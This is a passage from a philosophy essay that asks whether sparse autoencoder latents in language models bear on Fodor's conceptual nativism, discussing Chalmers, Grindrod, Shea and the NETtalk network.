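Deciding which dictionaries to admit is also difficult. If we admit any set of representations that can define the rest, the fallback may leave nothing primitive, since GREEN, TRIANGULAR and MATCHING are each complex under one choice of primitives. If we admit only dictionaries that reach some level of sparsity and accuracy, the answer depends on where we set that level. Finally, a latent that appears in every dictionary may not be primitive in all of them, because a list of directions does not show which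 ones have no parts.

### The reply that latents are not concepts

A nativist could also object that none of this evidence is about concepts. For Fodor, a concept must be able to combine with other concepts into thoughts, and a latent may not do that. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives examples from Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent fires when the model is being sycophantic, but someone can be sycophantic without having the concept SYCOPHANCY. Another is supposed to fire on unsafe code, and may represent the whole proposition that the code is unsafe. Even if the latents were concepts, a list of the active ones would not tell us what a system is thinking, because KILL and HUMANS could both be active whether the thought was "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

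Experiments give the objection some support. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests whether the set of active latents changes with the meaning of a text. The latents combined as expected in a toy model with artificial inputs, but in natural text the changes in the set of active latents did not match controlled changes in meaning. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) looks for units that combine a word with its grammatical position, such as "actor" as the subject of a sentence. Ordinary TopK autoencoders reconstructed the vectors for whole sentences well, but their latents matched these units less closely than the latents of autoencoders trained to find them. This difference is unsurprising because the ordinary autoencoders were trained without information about the units, but the result shows that good reconstruction does not ensure that a dictionary lists the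 parts of a thought.

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that a latent can be part of an activation without being part of a meaning. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips. We could rebuild many words from shared strips, but we would learn nothing from the strips about what the words mean. People can interpret many latents, which is some evidence for basic units of meaning, but Grindrod finds that the latents do not look much like the parts of a definition. In a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four latents contributed noticeably to the activation for "growing". One responded to forms of the word "grow" and another to the ending "-ing". The other two seemed to respond to first-person contexts and to verbs involving the body. Most of the contribution came from the latent for "grow", which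 left little of the word's meaning for the others to supply.

Fodor had raised a similar problem for definitions. If RED consists of COLOUR and something else, that other part has to distinguish red from every other colour. It is hard to see how that part could apply to anything that is not coloured, so COLOUR seems to add nothing. Grindrod also notes that the largest dictionaries have far more latents than a language has words, which is the opposite of what we would expect if latents were a small stock of basic meanings. This counts against treating latents as the parts of lexical concepts, but not against Fodor, who thought that most lexical concepts had no such parts.

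The objection is reasonable, but it also limits the evidence available to the nativist. If latents are not concepts, then splitting does not show that a network lacks a definite list of primitive concepts, but stable latents do not show that it has one either. Researchers would need another way to find the concepts. Chalmers describes one possibility from Feng and colleagues (2024), who decoded facts such as "Greg lives in Italy". When a model links a name to a country, their vectors share values in a particular part of activation space, and Feng and colleagues used these shared values to match names to countries. Representations that a model can link in this way are better candidates for concepts than latents that merely fire at the same time.

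If a network's concepts do combine freely, that may also help make the list definite. Peng and colleagues' theorem requires features to occur in every combination, which resembles Fodor's view of how concepts combine. The theorem doesn't cover roles, such as who loves whom, so it doesn't apply directly. But it suggests that the concepts a nativist cares about could have a unique decomposition even if other features don't.

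### The reply that directions only implement symbols

Fodor could instead accept that activations have no unique decomposition and deny that this matters. On his view, a neural network may be one way of building a symbolic system. Directions in its activation space would then be like the transistors in a chip, and the system could have definite symbols even if there were several good ways to describe its activations.

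Nicholas Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, presents this reply as half of a dilemma. Many researchers who model the mind with neural networks say that representations are distributed, and Fodor asked what they are distributed over. If they are distributed over neurons, he thought, the claim is about how the brain implements thought, and psychology can ignore it. If they are distributed over other representations, then new representations are compounds of old ones, and Fodor believed that attempts to define concepts this way had failed.

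The implementation reply would defeat the second premise if networks have a symbolic level, but a nativist cannot assume that they do. A network might give the same answers as a symbolic system while following different steps, like the two calculators that multiply in different ways. To support the reply, researchers would have to find states that function as symbols at each step. The experiments in which swapping "spider" for "ant" changed a model's answer provide some initial evidence. Smith's point about tacit representation is a reason for caution, because if a network follows the rules of chess without representing them, there may be no symbols for that part of its behaviour to implement.

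### New representations without old contents

Shea rejects both halves of Fodor's dilemma and holds that training can produce a new primitive representation out of things that are not representations. Shea's argument depends on a difference between carrying information and representing. The number of rings in a tree carries information about its age because the two are correlated, but most philosophers think that representation requires more. Before training, the units of a network carry information about the input in this weak sense, and training can turn some of that information into representation.

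One of Shea's examples is a network that classifies colours. For each colour sample, the researchers measured the light at 12 wavelengths, wrote each reading as an eight-digit binary number, and gave the network the resulting 96 zeros and ones. A digit represents something about the colour only as part of its eight-digit number. So if the network comes to represent colours as patterns across many units, it has not built those representations from ones that individual units already had.

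NETtalk, a network from the 1980s, learned to turn written English into sounds. Before training, the activations of its hidden layer, between input and output, formed no relevant groups. After training they formed two, one for vowels and one for consonants, and the network used this distinction to choose the right sounds. The input represented strings of letters, but Shea argues that these strings only helped to cause the new representation VOWEL, which is not defined in terms of them.

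Shea concludes that we need two lists, one of the representations that explain how the trained network works and one of the units that explain how those representations developed. Fodor assumed that the two lists must be the same, because he thought psychology could explain a new representation only as a rational step from the contents of earlier ones. Laurence and Margolis had already described how existing representations could help link a new symbol to the world without becoming parts of it. Shea goes further and says the process need not start from representations.

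The same could be true of people. According to one theory, newborn babies have an innate tendency to look at shapes that roughly resemble a face. This gives a second system in the brain enough examples to learn to recognise particular people, such as John. Shea counts this as learning, unlike a blow to the head, because seeing John gives the baby information about what distinguishes his face from others. In Fodor's 2008 account, the brain turns stereotypes into concepts automatically, relying on innate constraints. Shea replies that this still makes far too much innate.

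Shea's argument does need a fact about which representations are new. NETtalk acquired VOWEL only if no state of the network represented vowels before training and some state did afterwards. To establish this, Shea relies on theories of content, which try to explain what makes a state represent one thing and not another. One is Fodor's own, and another is based on the information that explains why the trained network succeeds. Both seem to give the same result for NETtalk, but they may give different results in other cases, and philosophers have not settled on a theory of content.

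However, the argument does not need a complete list of primitives. If we divided NETtalk's hidden layer more finely, for instance into a group for each vowel sound, it might be unclear whether VOWEL or the narrower groups were basic. On either description, the trained network has representations that the untrained one lacked. But it could remain unsettled whether a particular new representation is primitive. A new representation of digits in base64 might be a new primitive or only a combination of two old representations.

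Fodor's 1975 claim and Shea's can both be true of the same network. The network's structure limits what it could represent under any training, but within that limit it can still acquire new representations without building them from others.
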